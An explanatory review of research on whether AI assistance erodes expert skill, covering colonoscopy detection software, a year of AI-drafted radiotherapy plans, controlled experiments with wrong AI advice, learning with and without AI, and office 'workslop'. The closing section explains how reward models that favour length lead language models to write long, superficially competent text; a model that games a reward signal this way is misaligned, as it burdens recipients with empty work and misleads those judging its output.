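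Where doctors look affects what they find. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a randomised trial in which an eye tracker guided doctors to look towards the edges of the screen. Those doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of patients, against 39.2% in the control group, and spent about the same time looking. A doctor's search could therefore get worse without getting shorter, so the Polish withdrawal times might not have revealed a decline even if they were available.

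Some doctors see a change in attention as harmless or even useful. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". A doctor who leaves some of the spotting to software might spend more effort exposing the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. The Polish study did not measure most of these skills, so it can't show whether the doctors got better at them.

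In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about growths that the software doesn't help doctors find. The Polish detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas but can also lead to cancer. A doctor who waits for the software to draw a box may miss whatever it misses. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

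The Japanese study counts against the idea of a temporary drop in effort. Its doctors also switched between examinations with and without AI, for three years. If using the software in some examinations makes doctors careless in others, their unaided results should have suffered too. The Japanese doctors may have worked differently from the Polish ones, or general improvement may have hidden the harm. More simply, the software may have had no such effect, and the Polish rate may have fallen because of changes in the patients or the clinics.

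The Norwegian study can't settle this, because its doctors did no unaided examinations during the months when they were using AI, so it would have missed a dip in performance that later recovered. Together, the three studies offer little support for a lasting loss of skill. A temporary drop in effort and no effect at all both remain plausible.

In their December 2025 reply to the letters, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and asked for studies to establish whether the effect was real. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, likewise concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs. Press coverage has been less careful. In 2026 Scientific American reported that studies show reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers".

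### The benefit while the software is on

The Polish result also raised a question about earlier randomised trials, in which doctors using AI had usually found more adenomas than doctors working without it. *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (Hospital + Healthcare, 2025) reports Mori's suggestion that regular exposure to AI might have made the doctors in those trials worse at unaided examinations. If so, the trials would have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skills it had already weakened.

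*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), a much larger American study, compared more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 doctors at the Veterans Health Administration. The agency gave detection software to 42 randomly chosen facilities, while 97 others continued without it for the time being. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they did not. After adjustment, the odds ratio in favour of the software was 1.22 (1.15 to 1.28).

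Doctors at the comparison facilities did not have the software at work, so it is unlikely to have dulled their skills. The other facilities still came to outperform them, so the benefit is probably real. It is smaller than the eight-point gain that Budzyń and colleagues cite from an analysis of 20 trials. Mori's suggestion could help explain the gap, though results outside trials are often weaker for other reasons. Zhou's clinic at Stanford tried the software for three months and did not keep it. The clinic found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the software and 41.8% without it.

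According to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News), Veterans Affairs doctors' adenoma detection rose by similar amounts whatever their starting rate, and even those who already found adenomas in more than 65% of patients improved. The software did not increase the detection of cancers or sessile serrated lesions. The researchers had no record of which examinations used the software, so they could not test how well doctors at those facilities did without it. In a survey of 124 of these doctors, a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

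Trainees might face a different risk, because they could learn to look for the software's boxes before they can find polyps themselves. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial about the Veterans study, which warned that the software could hide gaps in trainees' skills until it is taken away. The limited evidence so far is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors in Kraków and found that those who had trained with the software later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it.

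The Veterans Health Administration has since bought the software for all its facilities. Now that its doctors can use it routinely, researchers will find it harder to form a comparison group of doctors in the same system who have never used it.

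## Radiation oncology: a year of specialists approving AI treatment plans

Specialists who plan radiotherapy for cancer decide how to aim radiation at a tumour surrounded by healthy organs. Unlike the search for polyps, where a growth is either there or it isn't, this work seldom has a single right answer, since several plans for the same patient may be defensible. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed a group of these specialists through their first year with AI software that drafts the plans. Several came to believe that their judgement was getting worse, but the study did not properly test whether they were right.

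### Why planning takes judgement

Radiation that destroys a tumour can also damage the organs around it. According to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a 2023 review, treating the tumour while sparing those organs is hard because every patient's anatomy is different, and planners often need many rounds of adjustment to reach a good plan. In the teams that Ehsan and colleagues studied, a radiation oncologist guides the patient's care, a dosimetrist designs the treatment plan, and a medical physicist fine-tunes the machines.

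Planners can easily check part of a plan's quality by comparing its dose-volume histogram, a graph of how much of each organ receives how much radiation, with set limits. But a plan can stay within every limit and still be worse than another. In a debate between two medical physicists in *Parallel/Opposed* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), Harms cites a study of AI plans for breast cancer in which dosimetrists adjusted 35% of the plans that had already met every goal. He thinks reviewing a plan has a qualitative side that the dose figures don't capture. For a patient with lung disease, for instance, sparing the lungs may matter more than the usual priorities. Cardenas replies that routine tweaking adds variation and work without necessarily improving care.

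Physicians also disagree about which plans need improvement. Cardenas cites a study in which three physicians reviewed plans and marked the organs where they wanted a change. For 83% of the marked organs, only one physician had asked for a change.

### A draft plan for approval

RadPlan is Ehsan and colleagues' pseudonym for a commercial product that generates an initial dose plan for clinicians to review and adjust. They do not say what type of model it uses. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*, a review, divides data-driven planning tools into two broad groups. Knowledge-based tools use earlier plans for patients with similar anatomy to predict what a new plan can achieve, while deep-learning tools use neural networks to learn the task directly from raw data. RadPlan shows its predicted doses as a band on the dose-volume histogram. Knowledge-based tools also predict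 a range of achievable doses, but this resemblance isn't enough to establish that RadPlan is one of them.

Whichever type it is, RadPlan produces radiation doses, so it is not generative AI in the usual sense. But its users are much more like the engineer with the thirty-page document than the colonoscopists were, because RadPlan produces a whole draft and the specialist has to decide whether it is good enough for the patient.

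### From faster planning to "intuition rust"

The study covered RadPlan's first twelve months of routine use in a North American hospital system with five sites. It involved 42 professionals: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. It drew on 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 observed sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. Thirteen of the 34 clinicians had at least ten years' experience, and eleven had four years or less.

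At first the software looked like a success, and one administrator called the numbers "gold." Planning became about 15% faster, the dose-volume histograms improved slightly, and staff said they felt more confident.

By about the third month, some clinicians had become uneasy. A dosimetrist with ten years' experience used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, but the researchers saw that she now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. She told them, "It looks good enough." She later said she might be skipping some of her usual tinkering because the software was so fast and its plans were decent. Nobody found any errors caused by this, and plan quality stayed within acceptable bounds.

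Others thought they were seeing plans differently. An oncologist with 16 years' experience said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. A physicist with 21 years' experience said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect. One specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly, and another to accepting suggestions with no idea why the software had made them.

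The specialists sometimes overruled RadPlan. A senior oncologist said he ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy because such cases reminded him why his own intuition mattered. Ehsan and colleagues report that experienced staff generally seemed to know when to distrust RadPlan, while some less experienced staff trusted it even in complex cases.

The complaints became more concrete from about the middle of the year. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they were slower and less proficient at planning by hand than a year earlier. One of them said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload if RadPlan disappeared. She had only four years' experience, so she may still have been building her manual skills when the software arrived. Towards the end of the year, people worried more about their profession, and some feared they would become button-pushers who signed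 off a machine's decisions.

During one workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch without AI. They finished it, but they took longer than they used to and found it uncomfortable. One participant described having "unlearned some optimizations" once known by heart. This is the closest the study comes to measuring unaided performance, but the paper gives no times or ratings of the plans, and it does not say how the researchers knew how long the task used to take. It is also unclear who took part, because the paper attributes the remark about unlearning to someone it lists elsewhere as a physicist. Even careful timing would mainly have measured how fast people make plans, and a dosimetrist who has become slower at that may still be an excellent judge of a finished plan.

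A few clinicians took precautions of their own, but most of their colleagues did not. One made at least one plan a week without the software. A physicist started a weekly bet in which the team guessed RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. The bet made people commit to their own view before they saw the software's plan.

### Showing who decided what, when and why

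Clinicians said they wanted help deciding how far to rely on RadPlan, so the researchers added a panel next to its dose predictions showing who had done what in earlier cases, when and why. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) had explored the idea through interviews with 29 people about an imagined AI system. At the hospital, the panel could include information that RadPlan had no access to, such as visa restrictions that had limited a foreign patient's treatment options. Only clinicians could see the entries, and they could hide their names.

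By about the fifth month, the panel had been in use for several weeks. Clinicians said that reading their colleagues' reasons made them less inclined to treat the AI's output as final, and that seeing colleagues override it made them notice their own quick approvals. Two said the panel had sharpened their manual skills. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed.

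These reports are encouraging, but the timing makes them hard to interpret. In the ninth month, about four months after the panel came into use, dosimetrists were still saying that their manual planning had got worse. Their skills might have declined further without the panel, but the study had no comparison group. The paper also attributes both the remark about unlearning and one of the claims of sharper skills to the same physicist. The researchers logged how people used RadPlan but don't report whether clinicians took longer over approvals or changed more plans once they had the panel, which would have been better evidence than anyone's impressions.

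When managers questioned staffing levels, clinicians also used the records as proof that the hospital still needed them. According to Ehsan and colleagues, this helped one team prevent a staff cut. In a later workshop, a physicist described records of this kind as "quality metrics that double as survival tools". People who have a reason to document the AI's mistakes may also have a reason to describe their own expertise as endangered. But the clinicians also admitted to careless approvals, which does little to make a specialist look indispensable.

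The researchers then wrote a broader set of recommendations with the clinicians, including early-warning signals such as a run of instant approvals. They tried these out with another group of clinicians and with software engineers.

### How much the interviews can establish

Few studies have followed experts working with AI for as long as this one. The researchers spent months earning the clinicians' trust, and they watched people work as well as interviewing them. As a result, the paper includes details that a test score would not show, such as the dosimetrist's habit of stopping after one or two plans.

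The paper's central claim, that expertise eroded, rests almost entirely on what participants said about themselves. The study had no comparison group of similar specialists without RadPlan, and nobody rated plans without knowing when or how a clinician had made them. The research methods may also have encouraged stories of decline. Interviewers probed for early signs of trouble, such as faster approvals. In one workshop, participants picked out passages in the records where approvals seemed too quick or reasons too thin, then labelled each as a subtle early effect of the AI or as a sign of lasting harm. The paper mentions no label for a quick approval that was sensible. Participants also helped arrange their drawings of life with RadPlan into a single comic strip that runs from optimism to a loss of identity. These exercises may partly explain why the events in the paper follow such a tidy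 order.

Staff at five English cancer centres have described a very different experience. Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 of them for *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*. The centres use AI to outline the healthy organs on a patient's scan, so that planners know what to avoid. The staff were overwhelmingly positive and did not feel the software was eroding their expertise. Most found outlining tedious, and one oncologist said that their expertise was not "drawing around lumps and bumps".

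This may be largely because a reviewer can check an outline against the organ on the scan, whereas nothing on the screen shows whether a treatment plan strikes the best balance. The English centres also continued to teach newcomers to outline by hand. One radiographer there said that time saved on outlining could go into perfecting the treatment plan, which is the work RadPlan takes over. But these interviews are self-reports too, and the staff's skills may have declined without their noticing. One oncologist, asked what would happen if the AI were taken away, said they could no longer do without it. That could mean the centres had too many patients to go back to outlining by hand, or that people had come to depend on the software.

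*An assessment of skill erosion on high‐dose rate brachytherapy treatment planning* (DiCostanzo, Allen and colleagues, 2025) tested planning skill more directly, for a treatment in which the radiation source goes inside the patient's body. Twelve physicists at an American hospital each planned the same nine cases twice, two months apart. All had once been competent at planning this treatment, but seven had not done it for at least six months. Those seven were less consistent on 10 of 19 measures, though the differences were small. A physician who did not know who had made the plans would have approved 21 of 28 from the physicists who were out of practice (75%) and 17 of 20 from the others (85%), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

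The study didn't involve AI, and without earlier scores it can't show that any one physicist had declined, but it does suggest how large an effect to expect. If physicists who did none of this planning for six months were only slightly less consistent, clinicians who still reviewed and adjusted plans every day had probably not lost much in a year. Blinded ratings of plans the clinicians had made without RadPlan, before it arrived and a year later, would have been a much stronger test than their own recollections.

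### Less effort, a lower standard or a lost skill

Reduced effort fits the accounts best. The researchers saw the dosimetrist make fewer candidate plans, and senior staff said they still took more care over difficult cases. If they had lost the ability to judge plans, the loss should have shown most in those cases.

Less effort may also have been reasonable. If RadPlan's first plan was as good as the best of the four she used to make, the dosimetrist lost nothing by stopping early. In one study that Cardenas cites, clinicians who didn't know which plan was which chose the automated plan over the manual one for 29 of 30 patients with head and neck cancer. Harms points out that in several other studies, physicians liked AI plans somewhat less in real use than in testing. Ehsan and colleagues made no such comparison for RadPlan, so it isn't clear whether "good enough" meant a lower standard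 or an accurate judgement.

The best evidence of a shifted standard is the physicist's remark that the suggestions had begun to look right even when they weren't perfect. He could apparently still see their flaws, but they bothered him less. The oncologist's rusting intuition is more ambiguous evidence. He may have become less sensitive to bad plans, or RadPlan's drafts may have had fewer faults for him to object to.

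The term "deskilling" fits the dosimetrists who said they had become slower at planning by hand. Their accounts are plausible, because unused mental skills can fade quickly, but they are about making plans rather than judging them. The specialists who worried about their ability to judge plans offered even less evidence that they had lost it.

Specialists may have approved some plans quickly because they were overloaded. Faster planning let the hospital treat more patients, and one administrator said the board wanted productivity to rise by 20%.

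## Controlled experiments with wrong AI advice and with no AI

The radiation oncology study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how its specialists would have changed in a year without the software. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who works with AI, because the groups are then alike on average at the start. In some of these experiments, the AI gives wrong advice and researchers measure how often people accept it. In others, people work with AI for a while and then work without it. Most of the experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks, and most tested people on something they were still learning, so they are better evidence of how AI could weaken skills than of experts losing them.

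### Doctors with flawed suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians took part, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Each worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

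These doctors were working in their own profession, had taken a course on AI, and could choose not to use it. Their medical training evidently did not fully protect them from wrong advice. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, which may explain part of the gap. A doctor who missed a diagnosis after reading a wrong suggestion might have missed it without AI too.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

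Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included people who had no AI, which makes the harm easier to measure. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

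In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

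People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. The drop of about 14 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8% rate of following wrong answers, because many people would have made the same mistake by themselves. That rate also counts people who had already made the mistake before they saw the chatbot agree.

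People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those working alone. But they did only slightly better overall, because about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, which had 485 participants according to PsyPost, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, some people earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Faulty advice still lowered accuracy in both experiments, though Shaw and Nave think money and feedback may have made people somewhat more careful.

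Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. It resembles automation bias and is a form of reduced effort, since people's ability to solve puzzles had no time to decline. They point out that deferring to a system can be sensible when it is usually better than the person.

Neither study compared experts with novices. Shaw and Nave came closest, with a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People followed wrong advice less often if they did well on this test, and more often if they trusted AI more. If professional skill gives similar protection, experts who lost some of it would also become easier to mislead, but results from puzzles cannot establish whether it does.

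### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people could do after the AI was gone. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that handle several jobs at once. Programmers often have to learn new libraries at work.

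InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but while they were new to Trio, 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience.

After a warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and code that retrieved records and handled missing ones. All had instructions and could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write a complete, correct solution. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid them all the same fee.

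Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, work out what code did, and explain the ideas behind Trio. The researchers left out questions that required writing code, to reduce the effect of syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, on the scores. Programmers can easily correct such errors with an AI or a web search.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner. That difference could be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience.

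The gap was largest in debugging (finding and fixing errors) and smallest in reading code. This may be because people without AI made more mistakes and so got more practice fixing them. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and more of their errors involved Trio's central ideas, which they had to understand to get the program running.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

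| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
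| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and they fixed their own errors. Those who kept asking the AI to find their mistakes took the longest and learned the least. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it in.

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers who would have scored well anyway. The overall gap between 50% and 67% is much stronger evidence, because access to the AI was assigned at random.

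The experiment shows that people learned less in an hour when they had AI. It doesn't show the "erosion" of skills that Shen and Tamkin write about, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger effect from AI agents, which leave the programmer with even less to do.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also measured whether people kept trying once the AI was gone. Their three experiments involved 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some had an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?" The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

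People who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the comparison was unfair because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with the assistant could reach three without understanding fractions. As a result, more people who were weak at mathematics probably remained in the AI group.

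The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank, with people who had lost the AI answering 71% of questions correctly and the others 77%. The first group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, people who had lost the AI answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

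In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in correct answers. So even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half the gap. The rest came from wrong answers. The comparison group had just practised on similar problems without help, which may have left them better prepared.

As with the programmers, the results varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. All these groups had done about equally well on the initial test, which makes it less likely that those who mainly sought answers were simply weaker, though they may still have been less interested.

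Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working without it begins to feel slow. This could affect experts too. An engineer used to getting a draft in a minute might come to resent spending an hour reading it, and so be more inclined to ask the AI for a summary. But the participants had used the assistant for only about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. Participants in the first experiment also earned $2.60 whether or not they got anything right, while a professional who has to answer for her decisions has more reason to persist.

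These experiments also depend on participants following the rules. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help when they were meant to work alone. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. For their main study, they changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance.

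### When students learn less with AI, and when they learn more

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, it ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised mathematics with their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

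During practice, students' grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with books alone. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but its users gained little lasting advantage from the practice. The Hechinger Report notes that a chatbot designed as a tutor does not necessarily help.

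Many students had simply asked GPT Base for the answer. Its method for solving a problem was also wrong 42% of the time, according to The Hechinger Report, so some students may have learned bad methods, which would be mis-skilling rather than lack of practice. But wrong answers cannot fully explain results like these, because the assistant in Liu's experiments had correct solutions and people still did worse after losing it.

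Other students have learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use ordinary AI tools scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%, on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead and wrote clearer and more relevant essays, again without AI.

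The instructions may account for much of the difference from Shen and Tamkin's result. The programmers were trying to finish quickly, while the students were trying to learn a subject and earned a ticket in a cash lottery for each correct test answer. More than half of the students allowed to use AI asked it to explain ideas, and the AI group as a whole spent less time writing and more time reading and searching.

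Contractor and Reyes also pooled estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found a modest average benefit of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from experiments where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from those where it acted as a coach. An engineer who approves finished drafts is closer to the first situation, but she could still ask the AI why it chose a design and work out her own answer before reading its reply.

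### Support staff during AI outages

The best contrary evidence from a workplace comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 people who answered technical questions from a software company's business customers by online chat. The company gave an AI assistant that suggested replies to some staff earlier than others, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those who did not. The assistant raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced staff.

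The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours. During these outages, people's chats were still about 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant. If people had merely relied on it, they should have returned to their old pace or a slower one. The improvement was small after one month with the AI and larger after three, as one would expect if people were learning from it.

Staff who had followed the suggestions closely from the start were faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them showed no improvement. Among the programmers and the online participants, by contrast, those who relied on the AI most did worst. A support worker who sends a suggested reply immediately sees how the customer reacts, which is the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought skill required, whereas a programmer who pastes in working code sees only that it works.

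The outage result is less certain than the overall gain in productivity. Outages were rare, the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had easier problems on those days. The researchers could measure only how long a chat took, so they could not tell whether staff solved problems as well as before. They also analysed new and experienced staff together, so the result doesn't show that experts benefited in the same way.

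### Experienced people

A person may need far less practice to keep a skill than to acquire it. The airline pilots in Casner's study hardly ever flew by hand, yet most could still do it fairly well. No beginner could have learned to fly with so little practice. Experiments on learners could therefore exaggerate how much skill an expert would lose under the same conditions.

But experts also have to keep learning, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment long experience did not remove the disadvantage of using AI. A programmer with twenty years' experience still meets new libraries. If she let AI handle every new tool, she could keep her old skills and still become a worse judge of her colleagues' work, because more and more of it would use tools she had never properly learned. The Finnish accountants had a similar problem when they stopped following changes in the tax rules.

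Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the assistant made the company's best support staff slightly faster but slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Even so, these staff followed its suggestions more often over time, and the increase was about as fast as among their less skilled colleagues. The researchers suggest that top staff may see little point in writing an excellent reply when an adequate one is already on the screen.

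That would be reduced effort or a shifted standard, which is close to what people fear will happen to expert reviewers. But the decline was small and appeared while the assistant was running. Nobody tested whether these people could still write the better reply themselves.

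## Office documents that look finished, and why models write that way

Unlike a support worker chatting with a customer, someone who sends a poor memo may never find out, because a colleague who can't use it may rewrite it without saying so. In 2025 researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, surveyed people who receive such work. Their article, *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), brought the word "workslop" into wide use.

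### What recipients complain about

In a survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, 40% had received workslop in the past month, according to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*. Respondents were given a description of workslop without the word itself, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). They said each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with. Among respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 18% said they had sent AI-made work that was careless, poor or no help.

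BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. But Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told AB, a magazine for accountants, that each instance took people only about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI. If the cost covers the full two hours, most of it would have arisen without AI.

The BetterUp survey recorded recipients' impressions, and nobody examined the documents themselves. Recipients often had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and people may suspect AI more readily when they dislike a document. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a separate survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. Offices also produced empty memos and bloated slide decks long before AI, and the BetterUp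 survey had no earlier figure for comparison.

BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result, because it advertises its coaching platform as a remedy on the same page as the findings. Jeffrey Hancock, the Stanford professor who led the survey, is a scientific adviser to the company, according to The Guardian's *Bosses Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026).

The survey is also limited as evidence about expert judgement because people could report only the poor work they had recognised. The engineer who approved the thirty-page design would not have counted it. The survey is therefore better evidence of failures among senders, who either didn't notice that their work was poor or sent it anyway. Kelly Cashin, a freelance product designer, told the Guardian that when a colleague's work confuses her, the colleague sometimes replies, "I'm not sure what AI meant by that".

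A later paper by the same team, *Workslop*, gives similar figures for recipients. Of 962 American desk workers, 38% had received workslop, which took up about 3.4 hours a month. This time 52.7% admitted sending at least some. Sending it was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little control over how they used it, worked for organisations that encouraged it, or did not feel safe speaking up at work. This pattern suggests pressure from employers is part of the cause, along with any weakness in the senders' judgement.

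*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,534 Microsoft employees, conducted independently of BetterUp. About 990 answered an open question about good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Nearly two-thirds of them said the sender should read and check the work first, and 187 (18.9%) complained that AI moved work onto the recipient. One person wrote that everyone's technical designs had gone "from babblespeak with poor grammar to babblespeak with better grammar", and admitted to doing the same because the company encouraged it.

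The 18.9% figure isn't comparable with BetterUp's 40%, because the Microsoft employees raised the problem themselves and nobody asked them how often it happened. But Microsoft sells AI tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate such complaints. The remark about babblespeak is also a reminder that some of these designs were poor before AI made the writing fluent.

Some employees say people at work tolerate workslop, which may mean that some workplaces are getting used to poor work. In a survey by Zety, a company that provides résumé templates, 39% of employees said workslop was completely unacceptable and that people corrected it, while 31% said it was somewhat unacceptable but that people tolerated it, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The reported figures don't include an earlier level of tolerance, so they can't show whether standards have fallen.

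### How training can favour length

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) lists "superficial competence" as a typical feature of low-quality AI content and gives the example of a work memo that is grammatical but empty. Language models write such memos partly because of how developers train them.

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it to give answers that people like. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to score any answer. Developers then adjust the first model to produce higher-scoring answers more often.

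Suppose that when two answers are equally good, people choose the longer one 55% of the time. They may do so because a longer answer is more likely to mention whatever they had in mind, or because it is quicker to see that an answer covers a topic than to check whether it is right. The reward model learns only from their choices, so it may give higher scores for length itself. The first model then learns to write at length, even when nobody wanted a long answer.

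*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews work from 2023 and 2024 in which reward models scored longer answers higher even when the extra text did not help. Developers also use language models as judges in place of people, and GPT-4 tended to pick the longer of two comparable answers. In one of the reviewed studies, it often picked a long wrong answer over a short correct one.

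This bias has weakened in some newer reward models and seems to have reversed, at least in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct answer to school mathematics problems. An older model was right 84% of the time when the correct answer was wordy, but only about half the time when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise. One was right 81% of the time in those cases, compared with 56% when the correct answer was wordy.

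*PIKA* (2025) found only a mild preference for length in a test that was not limited to mathematics. A reward model scored five answers to each of 5,000 requests. The answers it scored highest were 7.5% longer on average than those it rejected, and it chose the longest of the five 31% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. This doesn't prove a bias, because the longest answers may sometimes have been the best. But training repeats such choices many times, so a slight preference could add up.

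Borisov and colleagues wrote 304 requests that needed only a very short reply, such as the name of Australia's capital, and gave them to 76 models that people actually use. They counted how many characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer. The typical excess varied about tenfold between models, so long answers are avoidable. But a model that answers a factual question briefly may still write a bloated memo, because a request for a memo doesn't make it obvious how much is enough.

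### Credit for each added item

Preference training depends on somebody's overall impression of an answer. For work without a single correct answer, developers increasingly use a rubric instead, a list of things a good answer should contain. A checking model marks each item as met or not met. In the simplest version, the score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items, with deductions if the answer has faults the rubric lists. The developers then train their model to score higher.

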